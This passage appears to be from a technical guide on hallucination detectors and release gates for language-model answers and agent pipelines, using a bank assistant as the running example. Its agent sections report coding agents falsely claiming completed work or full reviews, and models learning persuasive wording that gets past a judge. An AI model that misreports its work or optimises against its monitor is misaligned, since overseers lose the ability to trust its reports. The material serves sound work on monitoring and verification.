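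The bank should test all the judges on the same answers, because this makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the test contains 100 errors, of which the retrained small judge catches 60 and the larger one 75. The larger judge catches 20 that the small one misses, and the small one catches 5 that the larger one misses. If the two were equally good at catching errors, a split at least this lopsided would occur in only about one in 250 tests. The bank should also compare the judges within each type of question, in case the larger one does better only because it has learned the task shortcut better.

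TokenHD's results on Gemini's mathematics cover the first half of this test. Retraining gained about one point, so the informative next step would have been to train a larger detector on the same data. Min and colleagues did compare detector sizes, but on solutions from GPT-4o-mini, which the detectors already handled well. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters added only one point there, and going to 14 billion added about two more. In Kong and colleagues' work on proofs, by contrast, training alone greatly improved the model.

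If neither retraining nor a larger judge helps, the bank should check the labels and the evidence before buying an even larger model. The labeller may have marked the hardest errors as correct, or the passages may not contain what a judge needs to recognise them. People can tell these cases apart by rereading a few dozen missed errors with the full rulebook.

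## Turning a detector score into a release decision

A release gate, such as the bank's cut-off on its judge's scores, is a check that an output must pass before it reaches a user or triggers an action. The result that matters to employees is the escape rate, the share of released answers that are wrong. It depends on both how often the generator makes errors and how well the judge detects them.

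Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The table shows what a gate achieves with two detection rates and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Detection rate | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Answers released | Wrong answers released | Escape rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No gate | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 70% | 35 | 95 | 870 | 15 | 1.7% |
| 17% | 8.5 | 95 | 896.5 | 41.5 | 4.6% |

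At the lower detection rate, the gate is hardly better than releasing everything, yet the bank still loses 95 correct answers. These combinations are illustrative. The 70% is close to the result of Obeso and colleagues' best probes, and the 17% comes from Zhou and colleagues' mathematics test.

If r is the generator's error rate, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

escape rate = r(1 − D) / [r(1 − D) + (1 − r)(1 − F)]

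When D equals F, the gate removes wrong and correct answers in the same proportion, so the escape rate stays at r. In this example, the judge would have to detect 83% of errors to bring the escape rate down to 1%. A better generator also lowers the escape rate. If it errs in 2% of answers and the judge catches 17% of those errors, the escape rate is 1.8%, about the same as with the old generator and a 70% detection rate.

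### Why a cut-off may not suit a new generator

If the judge's scores are calibrated, the bank can read each score as the probability that the answer is wrong, and set its cut-off by comparing the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Suppose releasing a wrong answer costs nine times as much as withholding a correct one. The two expected costs are equal at a score of 0.1 (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1), so the bank should withhold any answer that scores above 0.1. Calibrated scores also let the bank estimate the escape rate without labels, by averaging the scores of the released answers.

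A judge can be well calibrated and still rank answers badly. In *HalluScan*, the best-calibrated of six methods had an average gap of 0.083 between its scores and the observed error rates, but its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing. Another method ranked answers better (AUROC 0.638), but its average gap was 0.372.

A cut-off can also become wrong while the detector still ranks answers well. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width, with the curve for wrong answers centred higher. If a cut-off catches 70% of wrong answers and falsely flags 10% of correct ones, the AUROC is 0.90. Now suppose a new generator writes more smoothly, and all its answers, right and wrong, score one standard deviation lower. The ranking of wrong answers against correct ones doesn't change, so AUROC is still 0.90. But at the old cut-off, detection falls to 32% and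 false alarms to 1%, which doubles the escape rate from 1.7% to 3.5%. If the scores had risen by the same amount, the gate would have withheld 39% of correct answers. Moving the cut-off would restore the old rates, but the bank needs labelled answers to know how far to move it.

Results from real generators usually combine the effect of a different error rate with other problems. At the default cut-off of 0.5, the best probe by Rathmayr and colleagues had an F1 of 0.76 across all six RAGTruth generators, where 35% of answers were wrong. Its F1 fell to 0.40 on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, where about 10% were wrong. If the probe detected 80% of errors in both cases, the lower error rate alone would have reduced F1 to about 0.50. The rest of the drop may come from an unsuitable cut-off or from poorer ranking, since AUROC was also lower on these two generators.

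*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports a similar pattern for guard models, which screen replies for harmful content. Under attacks designed to provoke harmful replies, F1 and calibration varied widely depending on which model wrote the reply. Guard models trained on replies from several models performed better than those trained on replies from one.

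### Sending doubtful answers to a stronger check

Instead of releasing or withholding an answer on the judge's score alone, a gate can send it to a slower and more reliable check, which at the bank could be a compliance officer. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) adds this third option. In its notation, the judge's score w runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for answers that are more likely to be correct.

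Their policy has two kinds of error: accepting a wrong answer without the stronger check, and rejecting a correct one without it. If the stronger check costs 1, accepting an answer with a calibrated score w has an expected cost of a(1 − w), and rejecting it has an expected cost of bw. Here a is the cost of accepting a wrong answer and b the cost of rejecting a correct one. The best choice at each score is simply the cheapest of the three. Kiyani and colleagues prove that this leads to two cut-offs:

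reject if w < 1/b; accept if w > 1 − 1/a; otherwise use the stronger check

If a wrong release costs 20 times as much as a check, and a wrong rejection costs four times as much as a check, the bank should reject answers that score below 0.25, release those above 0.95 and check the rest. When mistakes are cheap enough relative to checks, the middle range disappears and one cut-off is enough.

The average cost of the best policy is

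V = E[min{1, a(1 − w), bw}]

where E is the average over all answers. The formula shows why calibration isn't enough. If 5% of answers are wrong, a judge that gives every answer a score of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated. But with a = 20, accepting each answer costs 20 × 0.05 = 1, the same as checking it, so the judge saves nothing. A useful judge must also be sharp, meaning that it often gives scores near 0 or 1. An answer scored 0.99 costs only 0.2 to accept.

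Real scores are rarely calibrated, and calibration can disappear when the generator changes. Kiyani and colleagues therefore also propose Selective Strong Verification, an algorithm that adjusts both cut-offs during use. It sends every answer in the middle range to the stronger check and audits a small random share of the answers above and below that range. Without these audits, thousands of wrong answers could be accepted undetected, because accepted answers would produce no feedback.

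After each stronger check, the algorithm updates the accept cut-off τ:

τ ← τ + η · 1{wrong} · (1{w > τ} − α) / q

Here α is the target share of wrong answers accepted, η sets the size of each step, and q is the probability that an answer in that range gets the stronger check. 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1, η = 0.01 and a 5% audit rate, finding one wrong answer above the cut-off raises the cut-off by 0.18, while finding one in the middle range lowers it by 0.001. Dividing by q makes each audited error count for itself and the roughly 19 others that the audits missed. The cut-off settles where about 10% of wrong answers lie above it. A matching rule uses correct answers to adjust the reject cut-off, so that the share of correct answers rejected approaches a second target, β.

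The guarantee makes no assumption about the generator, the questions or the cheap judge. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong answers accepted is at most α + Δ, where

Δ = (1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)) + ln(4/δ)/(3Nq)

N is the number of wrong answers so far, and q is the lowest audit probability. The margin Δ shrinks slowly when errors are rare. With a 10% audit rate, η = 0.05 and 95% confidence, Δ is still about 0.14 after 5,000 wrong answers. At a 5% error rate, the bank would need 100,000 answers to reach that point. With a target of 10%, it could then guarantee only that the gate had accepted no more than 24% of the wrong answers.

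In the experiments, error rates came much closer to their targets than the formula guarantees. With both targets at 5%, the final rates were between 4.3% and 5.4%. However, Kiyani and colleagues varied the step sizes and starting cut-offs by task and target, and a bank would have to choose its own before seeing the results.

One experiment used 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, DeepSeek-Chat scored each move, and a program that had the solution served as the stronger check.

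| Target for both errors | Puzzles solved | Stronger checks per puzzle |
|---|---:|---:|
| Check every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| No stronger checks | 33.6% | 0 |

With a 1% target, the system solved nearly as many puzzles as with constant checking and used 46% fewer checks. Savings were smaller on the hardest mathematics problems tested, where the system reached 60% accuracy with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks when it checked every answer. DeepSeek-Chat's scores discriminated less well on these problems, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.88 on the easiest set.

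In both experiments, the stronger check had access to the correct answer, but the bank's compliance officer may not. The theorem counts an answer as wrong only if the stronger check would reject it, so errors that the officer also overlooks do not raise the measured rate.

The guarantee also applies to an average over the system's whole history and all kinds of question. If the bank changes its generator after a year of good results, the average can stay low for weeks while the new model's errors get through. Audits will reveal the problem, but slowly. If 40 wrong answers in every 1,000 land in the accept range, a 5% audit finds about two of them. The bank could respond faster by raising the audit rate and starting a new count whenever it changes the generator.

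The target α does not limit the escape rate either. If 5% of answers are wrong and the gate accepts 15% of those while rejecting 15% of correct answers, the escape rate is 0.9%. If the generator's error rate rises to 20%, the same gate has an escape rate of 4.2%, even though it still meets both targets.

### Setting a cut-off from a labelled sample

Conformal prediction sets a cut-off once, from a labelled sample, with a guarantee that holds regardless of how good the judge is. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) introduced a version that removes doubtful claims from an answer instead of withholding the whole answer.

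The method described in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores each claim in a labelled answer against the evidence and finds the lowest cut-off that leaves only true claims. It does this for n labelled answers, sorts the cut-offs from lowest to highest, and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated share of answers with an error. With 99 labelled answers and α = 0.1, this is the 90th cut-off.

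The guarantee relies on exchangeability, meaning that the new answer and the labelled ones are equally likely to have come in any order. The new answer's required cut-off is then equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking. It exceeds the 90th only 10% of the time, so at least 90% of filtered answers should contain no false claims.

An answer also counts as error-free if the filter has removed all its claims. Suppose the filter empties 600 of 1,000 answers, and 100 of the other 400 still contain a false claim. The method has met its 90% target, but a quarter of the answers that employees can read contain a false claim. For this reason, Chen and colleagues propose measuring factuality on non-empty answers. They also found that high targets often left little useful content.

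When the generator changes, exchangeability fails. Chen and colleagues tested this on answers from Qwen3-4B, setting the cut-off either on answers from the same model or on older claims from GPT-4. With the GPT-4 claims, factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest in mathematics. Some entailment classifiers still met the target, but only by removing many true claims, and their advantage did not hold consistently for two other generators. People labelled the GPT-4 claims and GPT-5 nano labelled the test answers, so the change of labeller may explain part of the shortfall.

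In another test, they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, simulating a new generator that might make more convincing errors. Factuality fell sharply below the target. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the labelled sample brought factuality back to the target, but the filter then removed every claim from far more answers.

Even a change in how a provider runs the same model can break the guarantee. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, studied multiple-choice and classification tasks. Their method returns a set of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time. They varied the numerical precision of eight small models and their temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads probability across the options. In one test on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the sets contained the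 right option 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used to choose the cut-off. When the settings differed, the sets contained it 63.9% of the time on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

The problem was greatest at low temperatures. A low temperature concentrates probability on the model's most likely option, so a correct option ranked second can fall below a cut-off chosen at a higher temperature. In other combinations, the loss was small or the sets contained the right option more often than required. Compressing the bank's judge to save memory would also change its settings, so the bank should choose the cut-off again if it does this.

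One remedy Doula and Mühlhäuser test is to find a cut-off for every expected configuration and always use the most cautious one. This keeps the guarantee for each of those configurations. The bank could do the same for two generators it switches between, but it would then withhold more correct answers. A generator it had not included would still have no guarantee.

Other methods try to extend the guarantee to data that differ from the labelled sample. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) covers a chosen family of changes in the inputs, provided the chance of an error for a given input stays the same. In *CoFact* (2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues address inputs that keep changing during use. They report that the gap between actual and target error rates shrinks towards zero with more rounds and more labelled samples, and that their method beat earlier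 ones on sets that included real users' prompts. This may help if employees start asking about different rules. It will help less if the judge scores a new generator's errors like the old generator's correct answers, because the same score then carries a different risk.

A gate can meet any limit on errors by releasing almost nothing, so an operator may also want to guarantee that it releases a minimum share of answers. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies whether both guarantees are possible with labelled old data and unlabelled new data. It proves that if the exact difference between the old and new data is unknown, no method can always certify both guarantees when they are achievable, however much data it has. The paper's method therefore refuses when it cannot certify a cut-off. In 1,024 simulated settings, it certified a cut-off in 583 when it knew exactly how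 to reweight the old data, but in only 8 when it had to estimate the weights. It never broke its guarantee in these simulations. It refused when the old data came from SQuAD and the new data from NewsQA, a question set based on news articles.

Some guarantees limit the judge's overall mistakes rather than the wrong answers it approves. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to choose a cut-off that limits the share of the judge's verdicts that are wrong. If the judge's confidence is too low, it searches the web, and if its confidence is still too low, it refers the case to a person. But when wrong answers are rare, a judge could meet this or any other limit on overall mistakes by approving every answer.

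### Auditing what the gate releases

The most direct way to estimate the escape rate is to label a random sample of released answers. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%, so if an audit of 300 answers finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the escape rate is about 1%. When an audit finds no errors, this limit is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without an error. If the audit of 300 finds three errors, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

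Labeling 300 answers at five minutes each takes 25 hours. A sample of that size would contain about 5 errors at an escape rate of 1.7% and 14 at 4.6%, so it is large enough to detect a gate that has largely stopped working. It is too small to confirm a slight improvement. If the true escape rate is 0.5%, the bank needs roughly 2,000 labels for a good chance of showing that the rate is below 1%.

These limits assume that reviewers notice every error. If reviewers miss a quarter of errors, a clean audit of 300 answers is compatible with an escape rate of up to about 1.3%. The limits also apply only to the system that produced the sample, so if the generator changes, earlier answers do not count towards the new total.

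To estimate the detection rate, the bank must audit flagged answers too. In the earlier example, reviewing all 130 flagged answers would reveal 35 errors. If an audit of 300 released answers finds 5 errors, the gate lets through an estimated 15 errors per 870 released answers, which gives a detection rate of about 70%. But the true number of released errors per 870 could plausibly be from 5 to 33, which would put the detection rate between about 51% and 88%.

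It is tempting to reduce this work by letting the judge label most of the sample and having people correct its average error. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on what this can save. In the basic version, the judge scores a large number N of answers, and people label a further n that the judge also scores:

estimate = (judge's average on N answers) + (average of true label − judge's label on n answers)

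The second term removes the judge's bias. Dorner and colleagues show that even the best unbiased estimate makes each human label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They also prove that if the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it checks, ρ² is at most one half. Such a judge can therefore save at most half of the human labels, no matter how many answers it scores.

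The bank's judge meets this condition. With a 70% detection rate and 10% false alarms, it classifies 89% of answers correctly, while the generator is right 95% of the time. Its ρ² is about 0.15, so it would save about 15% of the labels needed to estimate the generator's error rate, far less than half. If it detected only 17% of errors, it would save less than 1%. Its pass-or-flag verdict doesn't reduce the labels needed to estimate the escape rate, because every released answer has the same verdict, so only differences in the underlying scores could help.

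A judge that agrees closely with human labels may still not save a useful number of them. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, judges that gave plain verdicts saved less than half of the labels, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat, but still did not save more than half of the labels when the judge was weaker than the model it checked.

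The limit is looser when checking is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the generator, each human label could be as informative as up to four without the judge. This may be realistic for questions that the judge can settle by comparing a deadline with the rulebook, and the bank could concentrate its human labels on the rest. The theorem also applies only to measuring error rates. The judge saves 15% of the labels needed for that, but it still stops 70% of the wrong answers.

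## The release gate inside an agent pipeline

So far the bank's gate has checked one answer at a time. Suppose the bank lets its assistant act as an agent that carries out tasks by calling software tools. An employee writes that a supplier yesterday gave her a watch worth about $400, and asks the agent to register it and tell her manager. The agent looks up her record, adds an entry to the gift register, sends an email and reports back. At each step it writes a tool call, and the tool returns an observation. The agent also writes claims about what it has found and done. The log records all of this, and anything the agent writes can contain a hallucination.

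| Point in the run | Example of a hallucination | Evidence needed to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool argument | The agent enters a supplier's name that the employee never gave | The employee's message |
| Reported result | The register returns an empty reply, and the agent writes that the employee has no earlier gifts | The tool's reply |
| Completion claim | "I have told your manager", although the agent sent no email | The log and the mail server |
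| Final answer | "You have nothing else to do", although she must keep the receipt | The rulebook |

*Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) counts a tool argument as hallucinated if its value neither appears in the conversation nor reasonably follows from it. It also counts false claims about what the agent can do, such as refusing a request its tools could handle. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) groups hallucinated actions by what they contradict: the instructions, the history of the run or the latest observations.

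The final answer may show no sign of an earlier failure. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse et al., 2026) describes a run in which a user asked whether the water flow in an industrial cooling unit had shown anomalies during a certain week. The anomaly detector returned nothing, but the summarizing agent reported anomalies.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Agents that make such claims have often done real work. One agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed the result to the wrong repository.

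### How well detectors do on agent runs

Small open judges have done little better than guessing on whole agent runs. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 693 runs from seven agent systems and asked 13 models whether each had ended in a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B had a balanced accuracy of 51%, Llama 3.1 8B 52% and Qwen3-8B 54%, compared with 73% for GPT-5. Finding the step that caused the error was harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 41% correct, and Llama 3.1 8B got less than 2%. The judges would probably do better on ordinary runs, because Liu and colleagues dropped every run on which four strong models agreed.

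Training on a few hundred runs has not solved the problem. Badave and colleagues trained three small classifiers on 225 labelled industrial maintenance runs and got AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.69. A prompted language model reached an F1 of 0.855, but flagging every run would have scored 0.812, because 68% of the runs contained hallucinations. The published counts imply that this judge wrongly flagged 36 of the 71 sound runs. Its prompt also included the expected answer, which a gate would not have. CHORD did better on tool calls, but it needs the generator's hidden states.

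Larger training sets help, at least for a narrower task. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that claimed success when the database showed that they had failed. The data covered 9,876 runs by eight model families. A simple classifier that used the words and word pairs in the agent's closing message gave these results:

| What was new in the test data | AUROC |
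|---|---:|
| Only the runs | 0.940 |
| The generator | 0.913 |
| The tasks | 0.825 |
| The business area (airline or retail) | 0.665 |

This fits the earlier evidence that a detector's performance drops less with a new generator than with a new kind of task. However, the generator test reused tasks from the training data, so the classifier could have learned which tasks agents usually fail. It also needed training examples from a similar period to the test runs. When Advani trained detectors on runs by 2024 models and tested them on runs by newer models, AUROC was about 0.7.

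The classifier caught 72% of the false successes at a cut-off that flagged 10% of runs, and half of its flags were false alarms. Those rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.94, which suggests they come from the easiest of the four tests. The best of five prompted judges caught only 13% at the same cut-off. The judges tended to take confident wording as a sign that the agent had finished the task.

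A large judge with the full log and a list of typical errors can do much better. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, a leading model, each coding report and the log of the work behind it. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it detected 60%, with a 4% false-alarm rate. When they gave it instructions based on the kinds of error they had found in other reports, it detected 87%, with a 2% false-alarm rate. Advani's judges were older and had to work out whether a database had reached the right state, while this judge only had to decide whether the log supported a claim. Yang and colleagues did not try the same instructions on a small model, so the bank would have to test that itself.

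### Where the gate can stand

The best position for a gate depends on what the agent can undo. The bank can delete a mistaken draft but cannot recall an email the manager has already read.

| Position | What the gate must receive | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before an irreversible action | The exact call, the request, the rules and earlier tool replies | The action |
| Between steps | The latest tool reply and what the agent wrote about it | Later steps based on a misreading |
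| Before the final answer | The answer and the complete log | A false report, but nothing the agent has already done |

A pre-action gate also needs a record of which steps have already happened. Otherwise it might treat a planned email as a sent one. The prompt in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) marks unsent replies and proposed changes as pending, and instructs the judge to rely on the original observations rather than the agent's hypotheses. After approval, the system should execute exactly the call that the gate checked, because the agent might otherwise change an argument.

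A judge that sees only the agent's summary cannot check it against the tool logs. It can detect contradictions within the summary, but it cannot tell from "I have told your manager" whether the email went out. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured how hiding part of the record affects judges. They took runs that a judge had assessed correctly and hid details in three ways, using seven judge models and four benchmarks.

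| What the judge could no longer see | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---:|
| The separate operations inside a combined tool call | 31.0% |
| The work of another agent to which the first had delegated | 30.9% |
| The earlier part of the run | 20.3% |

When the researchers restored the details, the judges recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, which suggests that missing evidence caused most of the losses. The measure counts only verdicts that were initially correct, so it leaves out any that improved without the details.

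Judges lost some correct verdicts by giving wrong ones and others by declining to give a verdict. Those that first had to identify their evidence were more likely to decline. On one benchmark, with the operations hidden, gpt-oss-20B lost 23% of its correct verdicts when it answered directly and 45% when it had to cite evidence. The larger loss is not necessarily worse for a release gate, which can send a case without a verdict to a person but would act on a wrong verdict.

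A judge can still perform poorly when given more evidence. In Advani's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an AUROC of 0.576 with the full run, 0.640 without the agent's closing message, and 0.632 with the complete task specification added. All three scores are poor, and the differences between them could be due to chance because the comparison included only about 200 runs.

A gate can also return its evidence with the verdict. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that extracts the claims from a finished run, checks them, and keeps the results so that a person can repeat the checks. It judged 445 runs of command-line tasks more accurately than the strongest ordinary judge in the comparison. The system uses a language model in six roles, so it would suit a final check better than a check at every step.

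### What ordinary code checks better

Many hallucinations in agent runs concern facts that a program can look up. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for coding agents that uses no language model. Before a command runs, the checker identifies the command's assumptions, such as that a file exists or that a software package contains a certain function, and checks them against the project.

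The test used 2,508 commands from failed runs. The StateMirror program detected 72% of the commands with false assumptions and wrongly flagged 6% of the others. Qwen3.7 Plus, the judge with the highest F1, detected 53% and wrongly flagged 30%. StateMirror typically took 1.5 milliseconds per command, and Qwen3.7 Plus took almost 18 seconds. The comparison somewhat favours StateMirror, which could inspect the whole project while the judges received only a summary. Most of StateMirror's misses occurred because it failed to extract an assumption from the command. It also cannot catch a command that runs properly but does the wrong thing, such as editing the wrong file.

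At the bank, code can confirm that the value in the register matches the employee's message, that her staff number exists and that the mail server accepted a message to her manager's address. A judge is more useful for deciding whether the watch falls under an exemption in the rulebook, because that depends on the meaning of the text.

A program should also check that the evidence belongs to the right object and version. In *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final code produced the required output, but it had never run that version of the file. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), an agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files. A program could catch both errors by looking for a successful test run and comparing the tested files with the delivered ones.

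A check can also be split between code and a judge. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files. A program determined from the log which files the agent had opened, and a language model judged only what the final report claimed about them. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. In 80% of those runs, the report either claimed a full review or did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had opened every file.

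### False alarms over a long run

False alarms add up over the steps of a run, as they do when a detector splits an answer into claims. If a faultless run has 20 checks, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one interruption is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

This assumes that the false alarms are independent. In practice they often have a common cause, such as an unusual document that makes every step look suspicious. The alarms then cluster in fewer runs, and if they always occurred together, only 10% of faultless runs would be interrupted. If the alarms were independent, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.5% per check to keep interruptions to 10% of faultless runs. The bank could also check only the two steps it cannot undo, which would interrupt 19% of faultless runs at the original false-alarm rate.

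*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) sets one limit for the whole run without assuming independence. The simplest version of the method takes the most suspicious score from each of a set of successful runs and chooses a cut-off that few of these scores exceed. To be 95% confident that the cut-off interrupts at most 10% of successful runs, the bank would need at least 29 successful runs, and with exactly 29 it would have to set the cut-off at the highest score of all. As with other calibrated cut-offs, the guarantee lapses when the generator changes.

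A stricter cut-off also misses more failures. To reduce this loss, Sadhuka and colleagues combine the scores so far into a ratio:

M = p(scores so far | failing run) / p(scores so far | successful run)

A run with several mildly suspicious steps can then trigger an alarm even if no single step would. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the false-alarm limit was 40%. The ratio detected 78% of failing runs with 31% false alarms, while the simpler method detected 36% with 12% false alarms. A fixed cut-off on the raw scores detected 84%, but its 60% false-alarm rate exceeded the limit.

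### Retrying until the gate passes

Many pipelines ask the agent to try again after a rejection. Suppose the agent gets a task wrong 80% of the time, and the gate catches 70% of wrong results but also rejects 10% of correct ones. In 100 attempts, 24 of the 80 wrong results pass (80 × 0.3), as do 18 of the 20 correct ones (20 × 0.9). So 24 of the 42 results that pass, or 57%, are wrong.

Retrying does not change this share, but it ensures that the system eventually releases a result. Across 100 such tasks, the bank releases 24 wrong results with one attempt per task and 57 with unlimited retries. The calculation assumes that every attempt is equally likely to be wrong and that the gate's verdicts on different attempts are independent, given whether each attempt is right or wrong. If the agent keeps making one mistake that the gate cannot detect, the first wrong result passes without a retry.

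Retries also raise the escape rate across a mixture of tasks, because hard tasks need more retries. Suppose 90 of 100 tasks are easy, with a 5% error rate, and the other 10 are the hard tasks above. With one attempt per task, the gate releases about 82 results, and 4.5% of them are wrong. With unlimited retries, it releases results for all 100 tasks, and 7.3% are wrong.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that a checker's wrong acceptances limit the accuracy of this method, however many attempts the system makes. On two programming benchmarks with incomplete tests, weaker models were more likely to write wrong programs that passed. With a penalty for wrong acceptances, the best number of attempts was often below ten. The bank could allow one retry and then send the case to a person.

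Useful feedback changes the calculation because the next attempt is no longer independent of the last. When Shan and colleagues told agents exactly which assumption was false, the agents corrected at least 95% of the flagged commands. A new command could pass only if the file it relied on existed. With a judge that reads only text, the agent may be able to pass by rewording the same false claim.

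### Training or tuning against the gate

Retrying selects among the results of one agent. Training the agent to pass the gate, or choosing the prompt whose answers pass most often, applies the same selection to the agent's future behaviour. Suppose the bank uses a gate with a 10% false-alarm rate to compare two prompts. Prompt B produces twice as many wrong answers as prompt A, but they are more persuasive, so the gate detects fewer of them.

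| Prompt | Wrong answers | Detection rate | Answers that pass | Escape rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10% | 70% | 84% | 3.6% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 88% | 18.2% |

If the developers select prompts by pass rate, they will choose prompt B. This can happen without anyone intending it, because selecting by pass rate favours any change that makes errors harder to detect.

Yang and colleagues describe two examples from other research. In one, a model trained to simulate software environments began adding assurances of success to its predicted tool outputs, which raised a judge's scores without improving accuracy. In the other, an assistant learned to add statements that its answers were helpful or perfect. But in another test they cite, persuasive replies with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons. In Advani's preliminary test, rewriting admissions of failure in a confident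 style changed about 20–25% of verdicts for both trained detectors and prompted judges.

The usual remedy is a separate evaluation that the developers never use for training or prompt selection. At the bank, this could combine human labels with direct checks of the register and mail server. If more answers pass the gate but the separate evaluation finds no fewer errors, the agent has probably become better at getting past the gate. The developers should consult this evaluation rarely, because using it to choose between prompts would start optimising the agent against it too.

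### Maintenance after a change

A measured detection rate applies to one combination of generator, prompt, tools and detector. The bank should therefore store the versions of all four with the gate's cut-off. If any of them changes, the pipeline should treat the gate as untested and send every final answer and irreversible action to the stronger check, however low the detector's score. To limit the number of stronger checks when the generator changes, the bank could give the new one to a few employees while the others keep using the old one with its tested gate.

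The gate can return to normal use once it passes an audit of labelled runs from the new combination. The bank should set acceptable escape and false-alarm rates before seeing the results. The audit should cover tool arguments and completion claims as well as final answers, because the gate may judge one well and miss errors in another.

Changing the tools can affect the judge even if the generator stays the same. If a developer replaces separate tools for registering gifts and sending emails with a single tool that returns only "done", the judge loses the kind of detail that Sheshanarayana and Goli hid in their tests. The developer should make the combined tool log each operation and its result.

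If the gate fails the audit, a small number of new labels may help. When Advani moved a simple text classifier to a new business area, 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class raised its AUROC from about 0.69 to between 0.79 and 0.83. This could be worth trying before the bank collects thousands of runs from the target system.

After the gate passes, the bank should keep labelling a random sample of released outputs, in case the provider changes the model without notice or employees start asking for things the audit did not cover.

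### Gates in practice

Published results from working gates are scarce. IBM's open *Granite Guardian* models are meant to check for several risks, including statements that a source does not support. *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports that the eight-billion-parameter version averaged an AUROC of 0.854 on TRUE, a collection of datasets for checking text against a source. This result supports using the model on final answers, but TRUE does not test tool calls.

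AI developers also check for false completion claims before they release a model. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores such claims in its published safety reports and that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists overclaimed success among the problems found in coding work. These checks measure how often a model misreports its work, but they do not stop a false report from reaching a user.

Workloft, a small company, published a test of a gate built on a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Churchill (2026), in *A 4B model caught every bad answer*, reports that the gate caught every bad output but also rejected half of the good ones. The test had only eight outputs, apparently four good and four bad, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The model's confidence was at least 0.95 in both the two wrong rejections and the correct ones, so a higher cut-off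 would not have separated them reliably.

Workloft has left the gate's blocking switched off, so the gate only records what it would have rejected. The company plans to compare these records with the verdicts of its more expensive judge. The bank could test a new detector in the same way while its existing checks still control releases. It would still need human labels to find errors that both judges miss.
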